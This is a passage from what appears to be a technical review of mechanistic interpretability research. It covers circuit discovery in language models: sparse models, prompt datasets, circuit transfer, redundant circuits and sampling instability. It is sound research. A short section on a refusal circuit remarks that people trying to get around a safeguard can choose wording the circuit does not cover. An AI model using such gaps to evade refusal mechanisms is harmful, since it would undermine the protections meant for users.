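The bracket circuit helped predict an error in the full model. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. In a made-up example, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did begin to close such lists with one bracket instead of two. Adding a code comment with unmatched brackets caused the opposite error, in which the model closed a flat list with two brackets.

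Each of the three explanations took about one researcher-day, including removing surplus nodes by hand and checking the descriptions by patching. This is one of the few explicit figures for how much labour it takes to explain a circuit, but the team chose these tasks because they looked simple.

### Size, computing cost and faithfulness

Gao and colleagues also pruned a dense model that was as good at predicting text as the sparse one. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss. Counting edges favours the sparse model, because nearly every pair of nodes that can be connected in a dense model is connected, so a dense circuit with the same number of nodes would still have more edges.

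The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the sparse models' nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but never close it. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But the team could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

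They found that the circuits still performed their tasks when every node outside them was fixed at its average value, and that ablating only the circuit severely damaged the full model's performance. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, which replace outside nodes with values from random text instead of averages. In 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's real computation. Pruning could plausibly cause this, because it favors any small set of nodes that solves the task, whether or not the full model solves it that way. The successful attacks on the full model are better evidence for the bracket circuit than its pruning score is.

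### Later sparse models

A circuit shows what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do something different on other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts activations instead of weights. Each MLP block in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token. A dense model that predicts children's stories equally well needs MLP blocks only an eighth as wide, but its neurons are harder to interpret. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict when the neuron fires. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model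 and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat". Ablating those neurons left 20% of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95%, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a task with many prompts.

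Like InterpBench, this model can be used to test other tools, since its neurons provide a reference. Korznikov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a layer's output from that output, with transcoders, which learn them by predicting the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's features matched the real neurons much better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers trained a dense MLP block to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons, which suggests how much harder an ordinary model could be to read.

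### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. The translations must be accurate, and a run that starts in either model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other should give the same prediction as the dense model alone.

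The researchers can then use a sparse circuit to edit the dense model. In a four-layer model, they found the sparse channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They calculated how much its activation would change if a double quote were a single quote, used the bridge to translate that change, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the model treat `return True` like `while True`, made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. These examples are preliminary, but they show that a node in a sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses.

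### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

EAP came last on InterpBench, but on MIB it found some of the most faithful circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmarks measure different things, since a circuit can be faithful without containing the right edges. But Gupta and colleagues also noticed that gradients in their InterpBench models were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. EAP's failure may therefore be a side effect of how the researchers built the models. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small models won't give faithful results on large ones, but EAP's results on MIB weaken that argument.

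Circuits in ordinary models are also less distinct from the rest of the network. In InterpBench's indirect object model, swapping any circuit component changed the answer at least 48% of the time. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the circuit found by Wang and colleagues changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside the circuit. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. A method that easily separates the two groups in InterpBench may separate them poorly when the difference is this small.

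The evidence on whether findings from sparse models apply to dense models is mixed. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so at least one weakness found through a sparse circuit exists in dense models too. Sparse and dense models also do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so this similarity doesn't show that the models use the same circuits.

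*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) directly compares the mechanisms of a trained GPT-2 before and after further training that makes its attention sparse. It checks which heads matter for the indirect object and greater-than tasks in each version. The overlap was above chance but limited, both for heads and for individual attention connections. The paper describes this as expected, because the extra training is meant to reorganise the computation. A circuit found in the sparse version is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers still have to test on the original by patching.

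Small circuits may not always require special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement in an ordinary language model. Those neurons may still be harder to explain than the ones in the quotation circuit, because each can have many other roles.

Gao and colleagues accept that they will not be able to fully explain a leading model. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms recur, or training a bridged sparse model only on data about a narrow topic such as deception. Replying to Gao's forum post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for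 complex behaviour to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and say that people might need automated tools to understand them.

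## How the choice of examples changes the circuit

A search finds only what differs between a prompt and its corrupted version, so the choice of prompts partly determines the circuit. Researchers also restrict the kinds of prompts they write, so the circuit often explains less than the task's name suggests.

### What a task dataset needs

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built datasets for four tasks that circuit researchers often use. One is the indirect object task. The other three are:

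- **Entity binding.** The prompt puts objects in lettered boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should name what one of the boxes contains.
- **Arithmetic.** "10 + 50 =" should continue with "60".
- **Sequence completion.** A list of names repeats and breaks off, and the model should supply the next name.

The model has to be reasonably good at the task, or there is no behaviour to explain. GPT-2 small got every addition wrong and answered only 11% to 55% of the entity binding prompts correctly, so Rai and colleagues excluded it from both tasks. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) filtered individual prompts, keeping only those that the model answered correctly. Llama 3 8B got more than a quarter of the paper's indirect object prompts wrong, and a circuit built from the remaining prompts can't explain those errors. For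 a test of gender bias, the paper instead kept only the prompts on which the model gave the biased answer.

Each prompt also needs a corrupted partner, and small differences in how researchers make it can hide whole classes of heads. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names in an indirect object prompt. Rai and colleagues replaced only the second "John", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sam gave a drink to". A transformer processes text from left to right, so everything it computes at the words before "Sam" is identical in both runs and gets a score of zero. That includes the output of the previous token heads, which Wang and colleagues found mark the word after the first "John". Some tasks have no obvious way to corrupt the prompt. In the bias test, researchers could change the pronoun, the professions or both, and Haklay and colleagues point out that each choice would isolate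 a different part of the mechanism. They used mean ablation over all the versions instead.

The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, because methods such as EAP-IG subtract one prompt's activations from the other's position by position. A name that the tokenizer splits into two tokens can't replace a name that it keeps as one, so the examples tend to exclude unusual names.

Finally, the answer normally has to be a single token, so that researchers can compare its logit with that of a wrong answer. Rai and colleagues could study arithmetic only in Llama 3.1 8B, because the tokenizers of their other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer causes a different problem on the greater-than task, where the prompt ends in the first two digits of a year, such as "17", and the model has to supply the last two. The tokenizer splits a four-digit year into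 three digits and one, so the prompt's format is unfamiliar to the model, and Llama 3 8B scored 0% where GPT-2 small scored 100%. The single-token requirement also excludes most of what people use language models for, such as writing an explanation or a plan.

These requirements help explain why researchers keep using the same few tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives four reasons for choosing the indirect object task: the answer is one token, success is easy to score, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison.

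### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Most circuit searches average the scores of each edge over the whole dataset and return one circuit. This assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. To see what happens when it doesn't, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks. They ran EAP-IG on 600 examples, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately. These are the faithfulness scores for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B:

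| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit and the entity binding circuit are almost useless on each other's prompts. The mixed circuit combines the two, so it does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

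Rai and colleagues found the same result in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with EAP-IG, and in the one pair for which they patched every edge exactly. The two tasks don't need equal shares of the mixture. In GPT-2 small, indirect object prompts needed to make up only 30% of it for the circuit to reach 88% of a dedicated circuit's score. Plain EAP gave the same pattern in seven of nine cases. One exception was arithmetic with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08, so it covered only one of the tasks.

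The size of the circuits probably contributes to this result. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the edges is about 1,600, compared with the 68 that ACDC kept for the greater-than task. A circuit that large has room for two mechanisms, but a much smaller one might not.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

A dataset for one task may already contain prompts that the model handles with different mechanisms. This is a more realistic danger than accidentally mixing arithmetic with boxes and keys. Researchers had tested published circuits on altered prompts before *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which describes those evaluations as limited and, in two cases, mostly qualitative.

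Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it, or 25,600 prompts in all. The variants change the complexity of the task (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter ("Person X" instead of "Mary"). The researchers compared only pairs of variants that differed in one of these respects.

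To decide whether a circuit transfers, they compare it with the circuit found on the target variant. Let f(C_i, D_j) be the faithfulness of the circuit from variant i on the test prompts of variant j. The shortfall is

Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

Let Δ be how much lower a circuit scores on a new set of prompts than the circuit found on those prompts. The transfer fails if Δ is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which is estimated by resampling. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with letters scores 0.83 on those prompts, and the circuit found on ordinary names scores 0.56, so Δ is 0.27. When both circuits are tested on ordinary names, Δ is about 0.13 for the circuit found on letters. The expected variation is 0.04, so neither circuit transfers.

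The table counts a pair of variants once for each model tested.

| Task | Variants | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The two circuits were interchangeable in fewer than a third of the pairs. Some of the one-way failures are large. When Qwen 2.5 7B has to name the contents of the eighth box in a list, the circuit found on such prompts scores 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scores 0.27. But the eighth-box circuit works well on first-box questions. It may contain the whole first-box mechanism and more, or the two mechanisms may only overlap, and this test doesn't show which.

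The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Changing names to letters causes failure in both directions in all three models, which is hard to attribute to chance. Three of the seven pairs are weaker evidence because they pass the threshold in one direction by two points or less. The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies three quarters of all the pairs.

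Some of the shortfall may come from the search rather than the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on three-person prompts scores 0.56 on them, but a circuit found on two-person prompts scores 0.68 on the same prompts, so EAP-IG had not found the best circuit of that size for three-person prompts. Overlap between circuits is an even weaker guide. Measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, the median overlap is 0.45 for pairs that fail to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlap by only 0.58.

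### Sorting the examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then finding a circuit for each group. Their version uses clustering:

1. Score every edge on each example separately, without averaging.
2. For each example, record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these records, which have up to a million entries, to 20 numbers per example.
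4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put similar examples together.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

The clustering uses no task labels. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task in all three models. The clustering also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those pairs, the clusters' circuits split clearly, with each covering a different variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker split. Random groups of the same size produced a split in two of the seven pairs.

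In the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently separate the circuits better than random groups did. This is unsurprising for pairs that transfer both ways, since their circuits may not differ. But 86 pairs transferred in only one direction, and for these, clustering missed differences that the transfer test had detected. In Qwen, it also failed to separate lists punctuated with commas from lists punctuated with full stops.

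Within a single task, the researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many clusters to make. The automatic rule they used for mixed tasks typically chose about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. Someone studying a new behaviour wouldn't know the right number, and would also have to work out by hand what the examples in each cluster have in common. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses.

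### Keeping token positions apart

Combining an edge's scores across positions in a prompt can also hide a mechanism. EAP sums them, so an edge that scores 5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of zero. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions would also outrank one that scores 8 at the only position where it matters. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of cancellation between positive and negative scores on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing it changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 4% when they only used a different sample of prompts.

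Position-aware edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge separately at each token position, along with the connections through which an attention head carries information from one token to another. This increases the graph for an indirect object prompt in GPT-2 small from 32,491 edges to about 590,000, but the resulting circuits are smaller. On the greater-than task, they use a tiny fraction of the edges in ordinary EAP circuits and are just as faithful.

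This only works if each position plays the same role in every prompt. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" have different lengths, so the fourth token plays a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" and "start year" that applies to every prompt. Designing a schema requires "tedious manual work" and knowledge of both the task and the model, though they don't say how many hours it takes.

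Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, drafted a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, merged the drafts, and used the merged schema to label every prompt in the dataset. A program checked that each token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in order. If the schema failed on more than a fifth of the sample prompts, Claude started again. The schemas improved when Claude also received a mask showing which tokens most affected the studied model's answer. With the mask, the circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas that people had written.

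The process still needed supervision. The share of validly labelled prompts ranged from 48% to 100% between runs, and the researchers usually needed three runs to get one above 90%. Valid labels were not always right. On one dataset, a person agreed with only 82% of them.

Schemas also limit which prompts a dataset can include, because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The indirect object is in different places in "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went", so Haklay and colleagues had to split the indirect object task into two datasets and find a circuit for each.

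### One circuit for each prompt

That split turns out to matter for GPT-2 small itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over examples altogether. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model, without a corrupted partner:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
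2. For each head among them, find the pair of tokens it connects, and split the residual stream at those tokens into what each earlier component wrote.
3. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the head's attention, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those pieces.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for many indirect object prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the template. A dataset whose prompts use similar circuits in one model may therefore use a mix of circuits in another.

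Both clusters in GPT-2 small use name mover head 9.9, but different signals direct it. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the same mark would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't mention this difference. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already noted that the existing literature did not distinguish the two orders, and found subtle differences between their circuits.

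When Rai and colleagues tested transfer in GPT-2 small, the circuit from prompts with the indirect object first scored only 0.52 on prompts with the other order, where a dedicated circuit scored 0.85. The circuit from the other order transferred well, scoring 0.55 on indirect-object-first prompts, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.59. So the order of the names affects the computation, but the second circuit may include enough of both mechanisms to handle either order.

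ACC++ follows the signals that direct attention but doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write such a signal. Language models wrote and judged the descriptions of these signals, such as "second item in a parallel pair". By a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma 2 2B. Each circuit explains the prediction for only one prompt, so researchers must still compare many circuits before they can draw conclusions about a task.

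### Making pairs from ordinary data

Most people who want to find a circuit for a behaviour have a spreadsheet of examples but no corrupted partners for them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call constructing good pairs "the practical bottleneck" that has kept researchers on the standard tasks. Their software library for circuit analysis, *CircuitKIT*, lets a user write one template for the prompts and another for their partners, then fills in both from the spreadsheet's columns. It discards pairs of unequal length and can grade a dataset green, yellow or red before the search begins, based partly on whether the model answers correctly often enough. If the spreadsheet has no partners, the library can create them by swapping names or other words, or use a search method that doesn't need them.

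Seth and colleagues tried this on 334 examples that test whether Qwen 2.5 1.5B refuses harmful requests. The length filter removed 69 of them, and finding and evaluating a circuit on the other 265 took four and a half minutes. A method that needs no partners used all 334 examples and took less than three minutes.

The circuit was found quickly, but it was not precise, since it contained 256 of the model's 364 components. It preserved 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the rest of the model received corrupted values. Setting the rest to zero instead lowered the score below the level for harmless requests, so the circuit alone leaned towards complying. Rewording the requests made little difference to the circuit's score, but the length filter had removed every rewording that changed the number of tokens. The tools for creating partners may find nothing suitable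 to change in safety-related prompts, so Seth and colleagues recommend that users write the partners for those prompts themselves.

### Stating a circuit's scope

Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit's scope should be the set of examples that share a mechanism, whatever task they belong to. That is a sensible aim, but their clustering can't yet identify such sets reliably. Until some method can, a circuit's scope should be the conditions under which people have found and tested it. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small favours the recipient's name over the giver's, in 15 sentence templates with single-token names, by comparison with prompts in which no name is repeated. That description is more accurate than "indirect object identification in GPT-2 small", which is too broad.

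A useful statement of scope would also include the examples that the filters removed, the circuit's size, and its scores on variants not used in the search. Each variant should have its own score, since an average can hide a mechanism that only a few examples use. The scope matters most when someone wants to act on the circuit. A refusal circuit found on 265 requests might not cover a request in another language or one hidden inside a story, and people trying to get around a safeguard can choose wording it doesn't cover.

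## Different circuits for one task, shared circuits across tasks

Even if a circuit is faithful, disabling it may not switch off the behaviour, because the model may have another way to produce it. Disabling the circuit may also impair tasks the model should still perform, if they use the same circuit. The usual methods of circuit discovery don't rule out either problem, but recent studies have tested for them.

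### Checking every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can try every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of these networks has only two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers wanted to know whether the explanation of such a network is identifiable, which in statistics means that the evidence and assumptions leave only one answer.

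Méloux and colleagues found many subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and the neurons in any one of them matched several different sets of logic gates. The researchers also started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that carry out its steps. A network could compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. The two candidate algorithms they tested both fitted the same network perfectly, each in several places.

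Language models are far too large for this kind of check, but their size is unlikely to remove the problem. Makou and colleagues point out that, among these small networks, the larger ones had dramatically more valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let people change that behaviour. That may be enough for an intervention, if someone tests the intervention itself.

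### Two circuits for indirect objects

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that perform the same task. Their method learns which edges to keep, much as Edge Pruning does, but sets removed edges to zero, so the circuit has to work entirely on its own. (They call such a circuit a sheaf.) After finding one circuit, R, they search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

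loss = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap,

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R.

Here l_e is the number that training adjusts for edge e, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the edge is likely to stay. |E| is the number of edges in the model, and each λ sets the weight of a term. The fidelity term rewards right answers from the circuit, and the completeness term rewards failure in the rest of the model. The sparsity term penalizes every edge, and the overlap term adds a further penalty for edges in R. Training therefore reuses an old edge only if the benefit outweighs the added penalty.

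On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits with perfect accuracy, meaning that each always gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Circuits A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that belong to at least one of them. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was more than 90% accurate. A and B mostly connect the same components in different ways. Each uses about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, and 64% of the components that belong to at least one circuit are in both.

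The last row of the table matters most for an intervention, because in this case disabling one circuit was enough to stop the behaviour. Removing circuit A leaves the model no better than chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and everything else outside A stay in place. B has the same score as A, so it would have kept the behaviour going if the two were independent routes, like the twin circuits Wang and colleagues imagined when they defined completeness. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or B can't function while the rest of the damaged model is running.

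### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times. The 20 indirect object circuits contained 7,382 distinct edges in total, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone were still more than 90% accurate. An exhaustive search among them found a three-edge circuit that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

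Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the full model. The three-edge circuit probably succeeds because it removes everything that normally directs this head's attention. The inputs to the head's keys are all zeros, so its key is the same at every token and its attention spreads evenly over the prompt. It then lowers the logit of every name it attends to, and "John" falls further because it occurs twice. The circuit would therefore favor "Mary", the right answer, without any of the steps that steer attention in the full model.

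Ablating any one of these three edges in the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. This also suggests that the model does not use them as a simple chain, since every edge in a chain would be necessary. Ablating any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, well below chance, and it is unclear why.

Whether the three edges are essential depends on how researchers define the task. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of prompts. GPT-2 small handles prompts somewhat differently depending on the order of the names, so they then split the prompts by that order. They found working circuits for each order without any of the three edges. Edges that seem essential for a mixed dataset may be unnecessary for each kind of prompt in it.

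### Does a trained mask find a route the model uses?

The three-edge circuit illustrates an objection to all these results, which is that the search may assemble a path that gets the right answer but that the model doesn't normally use. The search can turn any of more than 32,000 edges on or off, and its fidelity term rewards only the choice between two names. The path's edges and weights come from the model, but the values passing along them can be very different once everything else is set to zero.

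An experiment that changed the training target gives this objection some support. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and compared the resulting indirect object circuits. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when training rewarded only the right name, and 34% when training required the circuit to match the model's predictions for every possible next token. They think the broader target keeps edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more alike than they are. But a broader target would also rule out shortcuts that happen to favour the right name, so the higher overlap could equally mean that the search gets closer to the model's own computation.

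The overlap penalty also exaggerates how much circuits usually differ. Without it, two circuits found with different random seeds for the indirect object task shared 18.5% of their combined edges, compared with about 2% for random edge sets of the same size.

ACDC does not train a mask, but it also returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, so mask training does not fully explain the variation. That order is arbitrary because heads in the same layer run in parallel. ACDC's circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run. About half of a typical circuit was stable, which is much more agreement than the overlap penalty allows.

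The experiments show that different circuits for the same task can score high on both faithfulness and completeness. They are weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-2 small runs many separate mechanisms at once.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why such pairs of circuits should exist. They treat a circuit as a set of terms added to the residual stream and ignore normalisation layers. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, within a small error, whichever other edges are present. They also assume that the model's top logit leads by at least γ on every prompt and that the circuits shift each logit by less than γ/2. For example, if the lead is 2 and every logit moves by less than 1, the top answer stays the same.

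Under these assumptions, a circuit's effect on the logits is the sum of what its edges contribute. The proof then counts the possible sums. It rounds them to a grid with spacing δ, so that two circuits in the same cell of the grid have nearly the same effect. For circuits of s edges, each contributing at most B to any logit, the number of cells is at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits considered for each. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell. If there are enough more, some pair in the same cell must also have few edges in common.

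This condition is hard to meet. The proof uses a simpler graph with one edge per component, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The bound on the number of cells is at least 2^D. For 100 prompts with two logits each, D is 200, so the bound exceeds the number of circuits and the argument gives no guarantee in this case.

The counting step also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model comes from the assumption that circuits barely shift the logits. The theorem therefore describes how different circuits could be equally faithful, but only the experiments provide evidence that GPT-2 small contains such circuits.

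### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also do different things. In their main task, the model should copy a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C it should output D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that followed natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

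The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, a statistically reliable difference. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare words.

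To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found only for one band and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, whereas edges specific to rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

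The internal states were also interchangeable across bands. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, both within a band and between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference.

This method could have missed real specialisation, so Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers they had trained to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one memorised in training. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six of these models, and the method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% when the rule was the same, and the edges specific to one rule gave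 no benefit on the other.

Makou and colleagues therefore conclude that the copying circuits are different samples of one computation, and they call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization". An intervention based on the circuit for rare words would probably affect copying of common words as well. Removing a single circuit reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the others. This doesn't show whether the model has several independent pathways. They say researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out.

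The result has other limits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same broad pattern, but both tasks are simple and all five models belong to one family. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

### Why some edges come and go

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* offers a general way to think about this instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as the output of a statistical procedure:

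C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ).

Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of edge e, based on a sample of prompts and their corrupted versions. Λ stands for settings such as the threshold, and A is the rule that selects edges from the estimates. A different sample changes the estimates and can therefore change the circuit, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.050 and two edges have true importance of 0.052 and 0.048. If the typical sampling error is 0.005, either edge could be included in the circuit or left out.

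Many of the edges that Makou and colleagues found in only one band seem to be borderline cases of this kind. When they ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, 59% to 84% of the band-specific edges fell outside the top group that would make up a circuit of the same size. Core edges ranked well inside that group. They were also much more stable, with 57% to 82% appearing in all three runs, compared with 1% to 2% of band-specific edges.

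Repeating the search is a practical way to separate the two groups. Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping only the edges that most runs select. On the copying task, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. These edges are a better starting point for an intervention than the edges from a single run. Repeating the search with ACDC takes a lot of compute, however. Published circuits rarely come with an estimate of uncertainty.

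### Scoring components or edges

A circuit's score also depends on whether the test keeps only the edges that the search selected. Suppose a head sends its output to 200 later inputs, and the search selects three of those connections. In an edge-level test, only those three carry clean values, and the other 197 carry corrupted ones. In a source-level test, all 200 carry clean values because the head belongs to the circuit. The source-level score therefore includes the effect of 197 connections that the search did not select.

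Makou and colleagues measured this inflation on the core shared by all five conditions, not on whole circuits. It reached 85 percentage points in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the core was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and about 97% accurate in the source-level test. The edge-level result shows that most of the accuracy depends on edges outside the core, although the source-level result alone would suggest that the core explains nearly all of the model's copying.

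A good source-level score may justify a claim about which components are involved, but it provides little evidence about the particular edges listed. Someone who edits only those edges could leave most of the connections that produce the behaviour untouched.

### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

Even a stable circuit may be a poor target if other tasks need it too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

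For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked a model's attention heads and MLP blocks by EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each prompt's own circuit, C_i, belongs to S:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i| over all prompts.

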